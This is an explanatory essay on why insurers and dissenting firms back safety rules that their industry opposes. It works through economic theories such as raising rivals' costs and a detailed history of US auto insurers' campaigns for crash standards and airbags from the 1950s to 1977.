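# When insurers and dissenting firms break with their industry over safety rules

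## Why some businesses gain from safety rules that their industry opposes

When a government proposes a safety rule, the companies it would cover usually oppose it together, most often through a trade association, but sometimes a business breaks with the rest. US auto insurers campaigned for airbags while carmakers fought the rule requiring them. The chemical company DuPont backed an international phase-out of the ozone-destroying chemicals it sold, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported federal tobacco regulation. SawStop, a small maker of table saws, wanted regulators to require the kind of safety brake it had invented. Since 2024, the companies developing the most capable AI systems have also split over state and federal bills.

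A dissenting firm publicly supports a safety rule that most of its industry, or the industry's main trade group, opposes. Insurers and suppliers are often outside the regulated industry and so are not strictly dissenters, but they do business with it, and their support for a rule it opposes raises the same questions.

### Why an industry usually stays united

Suppose a product standard would cost five manufacturers $20 million a year each and save 50 million households an average of $4 a year in injuries and repairs. The standard is worth having because it saves $200 million a year and costs $100 million. But each manufacturer would lose enough to justify spending money on lawyers, engineers and lobbyists to fight it, while no household will give up an evening to support it for $4.

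In *Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) explained that when many people share a benefit, each of them gains whether or not they help to secure it, and no one person's effort is enough to secure it. Small groups can secure shared benefits more easily, partly because they can use selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to members who contribute. For example, a trade association may reserve its services for firms that pay dues. Coglianese, in an essay on George Stigler's economic theory of regulation, adds that voters have little reason even to learn about policy proposals, so they are badly placed to punish politicians who vote against their interests. Businesses with large stakes, meanwhile, can fund campaigns.

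The legal scholar Wansley (2015) concludes from this imbalance that if private interests are strong enough to block a rule that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire" and recruit other private interests to support it. That only works if some business would gain from the rule, or at least lose less with it than without it.

### Four kinds of business with a reason to break ranks

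Some businesses gain from safety rules because they pay for the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Auto insurers, for example, bear much of the cost of car crashes. Wiley (2014), in *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior*, credits them with a crucial role in funding research for vehicle safety standards and lobbying to make those standards law. Expensive crashes don't automatically lead insurers to support safety rules, however, since they can also respond by charging higher premiums.

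Other businesses gain because they sell what companies need to comply. A rule that requires a safety device creates customers for whoever makes the device or holds its patents, as a rule on table saws would have done for SawStop. A ban on a product creates customers for the maker of its replacement. DuPont's executives came to see that limits on the supply of chlorofluorocarbons would raise prices, push customers towards alternatives and increase the company's profits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

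A business may also gain from a rule because it can comply more cheaply than its rivals. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) cites the *Pennington* case, which involved an industry-wide wage contract. According to one economist's analysis, the contract raised costs more for small, labor-intensive producers than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

Some businesses support a safety rule because they fear a worse rule or a lawsuit. In the early 1900s injured American workers could sue their employers, and the results were expensive and hard to predict. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers, and 95 percent favored automatic compensation for industrial accidents, according to an earlier historian cited in *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002). The association then endorsed compensation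 laws, so in this case the fear of lawsuits moved the main trade group and not just a few dissenters.

One company can have several of these motives at once. For example, a patent holder that sells the remedy can usually also comply more cheaply than anyone else.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman developed the idea for antitrust law as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses money now for uncertain profits later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival stays in business, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. Regulation is one of several ways to do this, along with exclusive contracts and advertising races.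 Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

Their model has one large firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The large firm gains, even if it leaves its own output unchanged, when the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the strategy leaves consumer demand unchanged, the price rise works out as:

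price rise = increase in the fringe's marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* / (*s* × *f*))

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and *s* is the fringe's share of the market. The elasticities *e* and *f* are the percentages by which buyers cut their purchases and the fringe expands its output when the price rises by 1 percent. If buyers cannot do without the product, *e* is zero and the price rises by the fringe's full extra cost. If buyers stop buying at the slightest increase, the price does not rise and the large firm gains nothing.

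The same logic holds for two firms of equal size. Suppose firms A and B make identical heaters. A heater costs $80 to make and sells for $100, and each firm sells 20,000 a year, for a profit of $400,000. Every $1 increase in price reduces total sales by 1,000 heaters, and each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit given what the other produces. Then a rule requires a safety cut-off, which adds $3 to the cost of making A's heater and $12 to the cost of making B's.

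| Added cost per heater (A, B) | Price | A's sales | A's profit | B's sales | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100 | 20,000 | $400,000 | 20,000 | $400,000 |
| $3, $12 | $105 | 22,000 | $484,000 | 13,000 | $169,000 |
| $6, $12 | $106 | 20,000 | $400,000 | 14,000 | $196,000 |
| $12, $12 | $108 | 16,000 | $256,000 | 16,000 | $256,000 |

If the rule adds $3 to A's cost per heater and $12 to B's, the price rises by $5. That is more than A's extra cost and less than B's, so A earns $22 on each heater instead of $20 and also takes some of B's customers, while B loses more than half its profit. A would lose its advantage if its cut-off also cost $12. The price would then rise by $8, both firms would lose more than a third of their profits, and they would have good reason to oppose the rule together.

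The row with $6 and $12 is the break-even point. In this example the price rises by a third of the two added costs combined, so A gains only if its added cost is less than half of B's. If the cut-off costs A $8 and B $12, A has an advantage over B but is still worse off than with no rule. A company that can comply more cheaply than its competitors will therefore often have no reason to want the regulation, because it gains only if its cost advantage is large.

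Many of the costs of a safety rule, such as certification and legal staff, do not depend on how many units a firm sells. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with sales. Fixed costs weigh most on small firms. For example, a $100,000 certification fee takes a quarter of the profit of a firm that earns $400,000, and all the profit of one that earns $100,000. Such rules can drive small firms out and discourage new ones from entering. Salop and Scheffman show an exception to the result in the table's last row. A cost increase that falls equally on every firm can still raise industry profits if entry barriers protect the industry, buyers will not easily go without the product, and marginal cost rises by more than average cost.

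In the second row, buyers pay $5 more per heater and buy 5,000 fewer. A strategy that raises costs and prices without adding to the product's value leaves society worse off. A safety cut-off may well add value, and the table leaves out any fires it prevents. But A gains the same $84,000 whether the cut-off prevents a thousand fires or none, so A's support for the rule is poor evidence that the rule works.

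### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations, and he expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

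The two groups help politicians in different ways. Organized businesses can supply the resources politicians need to win elections, but a law that openly transferred money from bartenders to bootleggers would be hard to defend. The other group raises a real public concern, such as alcohol, which gives everyone a respectable reason to vote for the law. Yandle added that regulators are content too, because a simple closing rule is easy to enforce, and that full deregulation is unlikely while both groups vote together.

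The bootleggers and Baptists theory is better at explaining a coalition after it forms than at predicting one. The original article is a short essay built on examples, and Yandle himself described it as a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory also fits some dissenting firms better than others, because a bootlegger can keep quiet and let the Baptists argue for the rule, while a dissenting firm has publicly opposed its own industry, which often strains its relations with the trade association and its peers.

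### Strategic accommodation

Strategic accommodation means supporting a rule one would rather not have, because a worse one looks likely. In the heater example, firm B would prefer no rule, which would let it earn $400,000. Suppose the rule that costs B $12 per heater is about to pass, which would cut its earnings to $169,000. A milder version that cost B only $6 per heater, and A the same $3 as before, would let B earn $289,000, so it makes sense for B to announce its support for that version. An observer who saw only the announcement might conclude that B wanted regulation.

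Hacker and Pierson, who studied the Social Security Act of 1935, argue that political actors often take positions based on what they think they can get rather than what they want. Some historians had credited the employers who backed the act with creating it. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the few business figures involved, estimated that only about five percent of employers favored anything like it, and Hacker and Pierson argue that many of those did so because they feared something worse.

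Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, explains when it makes sense for a firm to support a policy other than the one it really wants. The policy must be more achievable than the firm's real preference, and closer to that preference than the result the firm expects if it does nothing. His example is the pharmaceutical companies that supported the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in exchange for concessions, although many of them appear not to have wanted the act even with the concessions.

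Scholars dispute whether this sort of support is usually tactical. Broockman argued that business groups disguised their opposition to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, once its passage in 1965 became likely. Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replied that many large corporations sincerely supported the program because it served their economic interests, and that no more radical plan was under consideration for them to fear. He also objected to inferring business opinion from the official positions of national associations. That objection seems right, and it applies to any claim that an "industry" opposes a rule, since many members of a trade group may be indifferent to a rule the group opposes, and some may quietly support it.

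To judge whether support is sincere, Broockman suggests comparing what the same actor said at different times and to different audiences. A company probably meant its support if it backed a rule before the rule had any prospect of passing and said the same in private. If it changed its mind a month before the final vote, it may change it back once the threat has gone.

### What a dissenter brings, and what it asks for

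Campaigners for a safety rule usually have a moral case and volunteers. A business can add things that are harder to come by:

- data, such as an insurer's claims records, which show how often people are hurt and what it costs
- laboratories and test tracks, and the engineers to run them
- money for research, lobbying and litigation
- legal standing, the right to bring a case, which US federal courts grant only to a party that can show a concrete injury of its own
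- credibility with legislators, who are used to hearing from an industry that a rule is impossible or ruinous, and who will listen to a company that already meets it

When an agency abandons a safety standard, an insurer can support its standing to sue by showing a court what it pays out in dollars as a result, whereas a driver whose risk of injury has risen slightly may struggle to show any harm.

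In return, a dissenter may ask for changes to the rule. It may want an exemption for its own products, a cap on what victims can recover in court, or weaker enforcement. It may also want a threshold that exempts small firms, or one that covers them if the aim is to burden a particular rival. Hacker and Pierson note that Massachusetts passed a minimum wage law for women in the early twentieth century only after allies of business had replaced regulation with publicity as the means of enforcement.

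The largest request is often for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also specify in a statute how far states may still regulate. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state laws, so a state can still demand more. A broader clause also displaces stricter state laws, making the federal standard a ceiling. Some clauses also block lawsuits under state law, because a verdict that a product was unsafe can have much the same effect as a state standard.

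A company that sells nationwide has a decent reason to want a single rule, since it may otherwise have to make several designs or build one to the strictest state's requirements. But a single rule can substantially weaken protection in some states. If three large states require a heater to shut off within two seconds, and Congress sets a national limit of ten seconds that overrides stricter state rules, buyers in those three states lose protection they already had. A firm that supports the federal bill is then supporting a safety rule that replaces a better one, so whether its support improved safety depends on what the states had done or were about to do.

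To judge a dissenter, it helps to establish what it stood to gain, what it contributed, what it asked for in return, and whether the split changed the outcome. Company accounts, testimony and draft bills can usually answer much of the first three questions. The fourth is much harder, and researchers have tried to answer it statistically by comparing large numbers of lobbying fights. Hacker and Pierson warn that a business may want what a law provides without having caused the law, because businesses can also come to prefer laws already in force. Most business representatives in Wisconsin opposed the state's unemployment insurance bill in the early 1930s. After it passed and neighboring states began to consider more expensive plans, Wisconsin's employers came to support the law enthusiastically.

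## How US auto insurers moved from the carmakers' side to the regulators', 1950s to 1971

In the 1950s, American auto insurers and carmakers largely agreed that careless drivers caused crashes. Police officers, driving teachers and many associations led by the National Safety Council called for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving, and assumed manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. Wiley recounts that insurers at first joined the carmakers in promoting driver education and traffic laws over design standards. By 1971, the head of the insurers' own research institute told a Senate committee that carmakers preferred fragile cars because replacement parts were profitable.

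*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) is the most detailed history of this change. Martin Albaum took part in the change as an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags. He also spent eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body that auto insurers fund, which supported his study and shares its copyright. He doesn't claim to be neutral, though he says the institute never tried to guide his positions. His account of events before 1966 relies heavily on congressional hearings and on *Styling vs. Safety*, an independent history by Joel Eastman, but his explanation of the insurers' motives depends on his own word.

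### Driver education and the Survival Cars

A few doctors and engineers already had evidence that a car's design affected how badly people were hurt in a crash. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, studied people who lived through falls of up to 150 feet. He concluded in 1942 that the body can withstand enormous forces if they are brief and well distributed. Ten years later, a study of Indiana crashes linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the car. Among those who stayed inside, most deaths came from hitting doors, steering assemblies or windshields. In 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked carmakers for stronger doors, energy-absorbing interiors and seat belts.

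The three largest carmakers did help to pay for some of this research. Ford built its 1956 marketing campaign around safety, with new door latches as standard and seat belts as an option. Customers ordered far more belts than Ford had planned for. But Chevrolet comfortably outsold Ford early in the model year, and many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Some Ford executives thought their sales would have been even lower without the campaign.

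Between 1951 and 1961 the insurer Liberty Mutual funded a project, led by its chief engineer, Frank Crandell, to design a car whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles per hour. His team modified production cars into two prototypes, Survival Car I and Survival Car II. Liberty Mutual had no way to make carmakers sell such a car, and they ignored or derided the prototypes. According to Albaum, insurers then stayed out of car design for a decade.

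In 1959, while that project was still running, three insurance associations founded IIHS. They represented more than 500 insurers and 80 percent of the US auto insurance market, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. The institute at first passed money to universities and other organizations working on highway safety, and its chronology lists no tests or campaigns from its first decade. When the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, he counted auto insurers among the supporters of the status quo.

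### How Congress regulated car safety without the insurers

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 first made car safety a federal responsibility. The pressure for it came mainly from doctors, Nader and a few members of Congress. At Senate hearings in 1965, Robert Kennedy asked General Motors' leaders how much the company had spent on safety research in 1964, when it made $1.7 billion in profit. They first answered $1.2 million, but the company later insisted it was $193 million. The following year General Motors admitted hiring private detectives to investigate Nader, which badly weakened the carmakers' opposition.

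Lloyd Cutler, a Washington attorney, negotiated for the manufacturers, and Nader was the main adviser to the other side. Albaum mentions no insurer in the negotiations, which is fairly good evidence that insurers did not play a significant part, since he had every reason to mention one if they had. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966.

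The Act required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles, which overrode inconsistent state standards. States had begun to pass seat belt requirements in the early 1960s, and Albaum thinks this made a federal law more acceptable to the carmakers, who wanted uniform rules for mass production. Accepting federal regulation partly to gain preemption of state rules is a form of strategic accommodation. The Act also required regulators to specify how well a vehicle must perform and leave design choices to the manufacturer.

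The Johnson administration's bill had listed reducing property damage among its aims. The final Act covered only accidents, deaths and injuries, apparently because the manufacturers had property damage removed. This mattered more to insurers than to almost anyone else because they pay for so many car repairs, and five years later their institute was asking Congress to reverse the change.

### Haddon and the second collision

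William Haddon, a public health physician, was the first head of the agency that Congress created to administer the Act. The agency took its present name, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in 1970. In the late 1950s, while working for New York State's health department, Haddon began to study car injuries with the methods epidemiologists use for disease. He adopted the psychologist James Gibson's argument that a body is injured only when mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical energy passes into it.

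In a crash, the car stops first, and the people inside keep moving until a belt, steering column or windshield stops them. Haddon and his collaborator James Goddard called this the second collision and argued that it mattered most. Even if a car's design had nothing to do with why it crashed, it affects what happens to everyone inside. A driver who would otherwise have died may only be bruised if the steering column collapses under the driver's weight or a belt slows the driver along with the car.

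*The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, an essay from Haddon's time at the agency, divided the problem by time. Before a crash, drunkenness, tire blowouts and badly designed roads make one more likely. During the crash, the strength of the doors and the shape of the interior affect how badly people are hurt. Afterwards, their survival can depend on how soon an ambulance arrives and whether its crew knows first aid. Haddon's agency worked on braking, driver licensing and alcohol, but he thought prevention alone was too narrow. Crashes have many causes, each needing its own remedy, whereas a better steering column protects a driver who was drunk as well as one whose tire burst.

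Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would, before it was scrapped, be in a crash that injured someone inside it. He was answering people who still objected that crashes were too rare to design for. Considerably fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the polio virus had developed clinical polio, he wrote, yet society had treated polio as a hazard to be eliminated. He also cited a preliminary estimate that new energy-absorbing steering assemblies were cutting driver deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 percent.

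Haddon preferred passive protection, which works without anyone's cooperation, as the chlorination of water does. Seat belts depended on people fastening them, and only about a fifth of motorists did. This preference later made him a strong supporter of airbags.

Wetmore (2004), in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*, describes the dispute of the 1960s as one between "crash avoidance" and "crashworthiness", and says some safety advocates wanted technology to compensate for irresponsible behavior. That approach suited insurers better than they had realized in the 1950s, because an insurer pays for a broken leg whoever caused the crash, and changing a few manufacturers' designs is easier than changing the habits of tens of millions of drivers. Wiley credits injury epidemiologists with dividing insurers from the carmakers by convincing them that better vehicle design offered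 greater safety gains and greater savings.

### How Haddon remade the institute

The Act gave Haddon until the end of January 1967 to issue the first standards, and he met the deadline. Nader complained that the standards merely reflected what manufacturers wanted, while American carmakers complained that they were too tough. In February 1969 Richard Nixon's new transportation secretary, John Volpe, asked Haddon to resign. IIHS made him its president almost immediately, and its board voted to turn it from a source of grants into a research and communications organization.

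The institute soon began producing its own evidence. Its observers watched more than 4,000 drivers and found that only 16 percent of those in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent of those in small cities wore lap belts. It also sponsored an analysis of North Carolina police reports, which found that wearing a lap belt reduced serious and fatal injuries by 43 percent.

In 1972 IIHS tested the kind of public education that insurers had long supported. It showed television messages promoting seat belts to half of 13,000 cable subscribers in a medium-sized city, as often as a major advertising campaign would, and used the other half as a control group. Albaum reports no significant difference in belt use between the groups. The result favored Haddon's view, though it doesn't prove that all driver education fails.

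In 1970 IIHS gave a platform at its symposium to Volpe, who had dismissed Haddon the year before and now strongly supported airbags. The institute also became willing to embarrass carmakers by name. In 1973 it reported that a Chevrolet Vega and a Ford Pinto had leaked gasoline in tests in which one car struck the back of another at just under 40 miles per hour, and it identified the parts that had torn open their fuel tanks.

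### Five-mile-an-hour crashes

One of the remade institute's first projects concerned repair bills more than injuries. In 1969 it began driving new cars into a flat barrier at five miles per hour and estimating the cost of repairs. Haddon presented results to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 1971 (The Press, *'Built-in fragility' of cars*, 1971).

| Test at 5 mph | 1970 models | 1971 models | Increase |
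|---|---|---|---|
| Front into barrier | $215.65 | $331.69 | 54% |
| Rear into barrier | $218.66 | $329.28 | 51% |

Haddon told the senators that a crash at this speed should cause no damage. He said manufacturers knew how to make cars more damage-proof but found it more profitable to replace fragile parts. He also argued that they could make cars more damage-proof at no extra cost to the buyer, by using features that absorbed energy instead of decorative noses and fringes. The repair figures support his claim that the newer models he tested were more expensive to fix, but they do not show why. A carmaker could have designed a protruding nose because buyers liked it, rather than to sell spare parts.

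The committee was considering a bill to let the transportation secretary set standards for reducing property damage, a goal that had been dropped from the 1966 Act. Late in 1972 Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act, which promoted bumper standards and better information for consumers about vehicle losses.

IIHS's *First results of new crash tests* (2007) credits the institute's barrier tests with leading to the first federal bumper rules. Reason's *Billion Dollar Bumpers*, a hostile magazine account, also attributes the legislation to the insurance lobby and says the lobby used the test results to condemn the carmakers. Both publishers had some reason to exaggerate the insurers' influence, since IIHS could take credit for the rules and Reason could blame the insurers for them. Still, the tests came first, then the testimony, then the law, which is consistent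 with that influence, and the insurers' role is much easier to trace here than in the history of the 1966 Act.

The bumper standard, the rule that most directly served insurers' interests, was only partly worth its cost to drivers. According to Indie Auto's blog post *Hemmings highlights late 70s attack against U.S. bumper regulations* (2020), a later federal evaluation found that front bumpers had reduced the frequency of damage by 28 to 37 percent and were worth their cost, including the extra fuel needed to carry their weight. It found that rear bumpers cost more than they saved, partly because cars suffer less damage at the back. The post also describes how the Reagan administration cut the test speed from 5 to 2.5 miles per hour for cars built after 1982.

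### Why would an insurer want fewer losses?

Insurers pay for crashes, but their premiums rise and fall with their losses. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums, pays $70 million in claims and spends $25 million on running the business, leaving a profit of $5 million. Then safer cars halve its claims, and competition and regulators eventually halve its premiums. If its expenses also halve, its profit falls to $2.5 million. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further, arguing that insurers can profit from greater harm and may lobby against technology that would reduce it.

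The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* takes a more favorable view, describing how insurers pool information about risks and adjust premiums so that policyholders learn which precautions are worth taking. This works best when the policyholder controls the risk. A driver can slow down to earn a lower premium but cannot redesign the steering column. The carmaker can, but premiums affect it only if buyers choose cars partly by the cost of insuring them. An insurer that wants safer steering columns therefore has some reason to ask the government to require them, though this does not explain why the insurer would want them.

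One possible reason is that premiums adjust slowly, so in the short run insurers earn more when claims fall and less when they rise, even if premiums catch up in the end. Insurers set premiums in advance, and state regulators could resist increases. If claims in the example rise by 10 percent before the insurer can raise its premiums, it pays out $77 million and loses $2 million. If claims fall by 10 percent, it makes $12 million until premiums come down.

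Inflation makes the delay more expensive, and the timing fits. Inflationary pressure became obvious in 1968, and IIHS hired Haddon the next year. Albaum writes that in the late 1960s insurers began to see federal safety rules as a way to slow the premium increases that had periodically led states to tighten insurance regulation. But his best evidence is from 1974. Early that year, federal officials froze auto premiums for about two months while repair and medical costs were climbing quickly. The same year, insurers representing most of the industry's business supported, for the first time, a federal rule requiring passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people without their having to do anything. The freeze helps explain that decision, but it cannot explain why insurers hired Haddon five years earlier.

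For the insurers' motives, Albaum cites only his own experience on the IIHS board, where he served for eighteen years until 1991. He must have joined in about 1973, so he could have seen the board respond to the premium freeze, but he was not on it when it hired Haddon.

Ownership explains less of the shift. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, so no outside shareholders profit from a larger volume of premiums, and the insurer may try harder to keep costs down. Liberty Mutual, which built the Survival Cars, was a mutual, but Allstate, which became the most outspoken insurer in the airbag fight, belonged to the retailer Sears.

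Public anger over premiums probably had some influence, though the evidence is indirect. Insurers asking state regulators for a rate increase had to explain why their costs were rising, and Haddon's tests gave them a convenient way to blame the carmakers. The institute's early attention to dented bumpers also suggests that its members were worried about the price of insurance as well as injuries.

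Personal conviction also mattered. Haddon held his views long before insurers paid him, and Albaum says that he and Donald Schaffer, Allstate's general counsel, convinced the industry that passive restraints would control costs. Since the industry needed convincing, its financial interest was probably not enough by itself. Insurers had also left the fight for the 1966 Act to others, even though annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Rising costs, which insurers could not pass on quickly, probably made them willing to pay for a program that Haddon already believed in.

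Even then, most insurers were slow to confront the carmakers over safety standards. Allstate was the only auto insurer to comment on the government's first proposed rule for passive restraints before the comment period closed in August 1970. Haddon did not comment either.

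## The insurers' fight for the airbag rule, 1969 to 1983

In a frontal crash, an airbag inflates in a fraction of a second and cushions people who would otherwise hit the steering wheel or dashboard. In the late 1960s Ford and a parts maker, Eaton, Yale and Towne, were developing one together. Federal regulators wanted airbags in every car, but the 1966 Act left design to the manufacturers, so the regulators proposed to require passive restraints, which could be either airbags or automatic belts that move into place when the door shuts. In 1969 almost everyone assumed that carmakers would choose airbags, but by 1981 nearly all carmakers planned to use belts. The legal fight that ended in the Supreme Court was largely about that choice.

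### From the first proposal to the White House, 1969 to 1972

In June 1969 John Volpe, Nixon's transportation secretary, approved an early notice of a standard that would take effect by January 1972. Carmakers were not yet hostile, and at a public meeting that August the three largest American manufacturers supported the idea of airbags but asked for more time. Ford tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but it failed to inflate.

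The formal proposal of May 1970 would have required passive protection from January 1973 for every seat, in frontal, side and rollover crashes. General Motors replied with a schedule that would have made airbags standard in all its cars by the 1975 model year. In its comment, Allstate asked for less than the government had proposed, with airbags for only the front right passenger in 1973 and for the other seats a year later.

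NHTSA issued a final rule in November 1970 and revised it the following March. The rule required cars to have passive protection in the front seats from August 1973. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors asked a federal appeals court to overturn it.

On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, met Nixon in the Oval Office. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags, and Nixon said he would see what he could do. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy assistant, testified many years later that Nixon told him to order Volpe to stop the airbag regulations. Volpe objected strongly and asked to hear it from the president himself. Albaum cites a White House memorandum from August 1971 that largely confirms Ehrlichman's account.

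In October 1971 NHTSA postponed the passive restraint requirement by two years, to August 1975. Until then carmakers could install an ignition interlock, which prevents a car from starting until the people in front have buckled up. Ralph Nader and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group he had helped found, suspected that the White House had intervened and went to court for the documents. A judge refused their request in January 1972.

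The appeals court decided the carmakers' own case in December 1972. It sided with NHTSA on the main legal argument, holding that the agency could require technology the industry had not yet fully developed and could reasonably prefer passive restraints to ordinary belts. But it sent the rule back because NHTSA had specified its crash-test dummies too loosely for tests to be repeatable, which left the agency without a rule it could enforce.

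### Allstate's campaign

Allstate led the insurers' side for most of the 1970s, under its chief executive, Archie Boe, and its general counsel, Donald Schaffer. At an engineering conference in May 1972, Schaffer said that carmakers were resisting airbags for "politico-economic and philosophic reasons", not because the technology was unready. He was partly right, as the Oval Office meeting shows, but General Motors had also found real problems, including a danger to children too close to an airbag when it inflated.

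Very few cars had airbags, so Allstate bought some that did for its employees to drive. It started with Mercurys from Ford and some of the first thousand airbag-equipped Chevrolets, and by 1974 it had 450 large cars and was adding 75 smaller Volvos. It also advertised airbags on television and in print. One newspaper advertisement featured James Jonas, a doctor who had walked away from a high-speed collision with a sprained wrist and then bought another Buick with airbags.

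Allstate also had people who could check the carmakers' figures. In 1973 General Motors asked four of its engineers to judge how many people would have survived 706 fatal crashes with different kinds of protection. They concluded that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent, and lap and shoulder belts 31 percent if everyone had worn them. John Trees, an Allstate actuary, told a Senate committee that the sample was biased. About half the cases came from a General Motors subsidiary that insured cars against physical damage but not liability, so its files contained too many single-car crashes, which tend to be more severe. Few consumer groups would have spotted this problem. General Motors did not withdraw or change the study.

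In September 1973 Schaffer told the transportation secretary that Allstate would take 30 percent off the premiums for medical payments and personal injury protection on cars with airbags. Nationwide announced a similar discount in 1975. These offers let regulators argue that buyers would recover some of the cost of airbags, but committed the insurers to very little. The discounts applied to only part of a driver's premium, and General Motors sold only 10,243 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. The discounts would become expensive only if the rule took effect, and by then insurers would know whether airbags reduced claims.

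State Farm refused to offer a discount until it had claims data. This was the more conventional way to run an insurance company, but it made State Farm less useful to the campaign.

### How the rule survived the interlock

The ignition interlock reached new cars in the 1974 model year and increased belt use. IIHS observed 44 percent of city drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 8 percent in cars with only a buzzer and a light. Drivers hated it, and many had it disconnected. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to ban the interlock and to guarantee that carmakers could always offer belts instead of passive restraints. The guarantee would have ended the airbag rule.

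Allstate and IIHS lobbied against the proposed restriction on passive-restraint rules, along with the National Safety Council, the Center for Auto Safety and an association of doctors who specialized in car injuries. The final law banned the interlock but still allowed NHTSA to require passive restraints if it held hearings and gave Congress 60 days to object. It is hard to say how much the insurers influenced this outcome, since the transportation secretary had also opposed the restriction. At the least, they helped preserve the rule when Congress was angriest about safety regulation.

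The companies that made airbags were more cautious allies. They had the most obvious reason to want the rule, but carmakers were their customers. In 1970 Eaton praised the rule's aims but agreed with the carmakers that the timetable was impossible. By 1975 several potential suppliers had stopped production work because they could not count on any orders. Allied Chemical told NHTSA that it did not expect to produce airbags on a meaningful scale without a federal mandate. Other suppliers would not go that far, but they explained how they had solved problems that the carmakers kept raising. Seat belt makers, whose product airbags might replace, wanted laws requiring people to wear belts.

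At the same hearings Haddon showed films of crash tests, and John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive, presented a cost-benefit study that Allstate had commissioned. It was much more favorable to airbags than NHTSA's. To address the concern about children, IIHS researchers observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found only 123 sitting or standing where an inflating airbag would hit them early. This was weak reassurance, because 123 is almost 3 percent of the children observed, and passenger airbags did later injure and kill children. The insurers' research was better than most of what advocates could have produced by themselves, but the people who did it had already chosen a side.

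### Coleman's plan and the Adams rule

William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, took over the decision in 1976. His department's estimates of the yearly benefits of different kinds of protection, which Albaum reproduces, show why belt use mattered so much.

| Protection | Deaths prevented | Value of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belts: 15% wear lap and shoulder, 5% lap only | 3,000 | $1.2 billion |
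| Ordinary belts: 35% wear lap and shoulder, 5% lap only | 6,300 | $2.5 billion |
| Automatic belts: 60% use | 9,800 | $3.8 billion |
| Front airbags: 20% also wear lap belts | 12,100 | $4.5 billion |

The first row was close to what Americans actually did. Coleman accepted that airbags worked and could be made at a reasonable cost, and he raised his department's estimate of their effectiveness after seeing figures from the insurance industry. But he thought the public would reject them, as it had rejected the interlock, and that Congress would then overturn the rule.

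The evidence on public opinion was weak on both sides. General Motors had sold few airbags, but a *Wall Street Journal* reporter found that its dealers often discouraged customers from buying them. In an IIHS survey, about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them. Among buyers of large Oldsmobiles surveyed by General Motors, only 1 percent were very interested in airbags at $300, though about a third were at $100.

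In December 1976 Coleman decided to persuade carmakers to sell airbags voluntarily and let the public get used to them. Schaffer represented Allstate in the negotiations. The agreements, announced two days before President Ford left office, committed Ford Motor Company to build 140,000 cars with driver's airbags and General Motors to have capacity for 300,000 cars with airbags. Mercedes-Benz promised 2,250 over two model years. Allstate, Nationwide and Volkswagen's insurance company confirmed that they would discount certain premiums by 30 percent for cars with full front airbags. But the manufacturers had insisted on a right to withdraw if the government proposed another passive restraint rule.

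Brock Adams, the Carter administration's new transportation secretary, held hearings in April 1977 and issued a final rule on June 30. The rule required passive restraints in large cars from September 1981, mid-size cars from September 1982 and all cars from September 1983.

Insurers supplied several of the arguments that Adams used to defend the rule. Carmakers feared lawsuits over faulty airbags, so Allstate offered to sell General Motors product liability insurance for cars with airbags at the same rate as for cars without them. Unlike the discounts, that offer put a large amount of Allstate's own money at risk. Nationwide estimated that insurers would save $32.50 a car if every car had airbags. This was apparently a yearly figure, since the department discounted it before comparing it with the price. Before interest and running costs, savings at that rate would cover the price of a set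 of airbags in less than four years at the department's estimate of $112, or in about seven years at Ford's estimate of $235.

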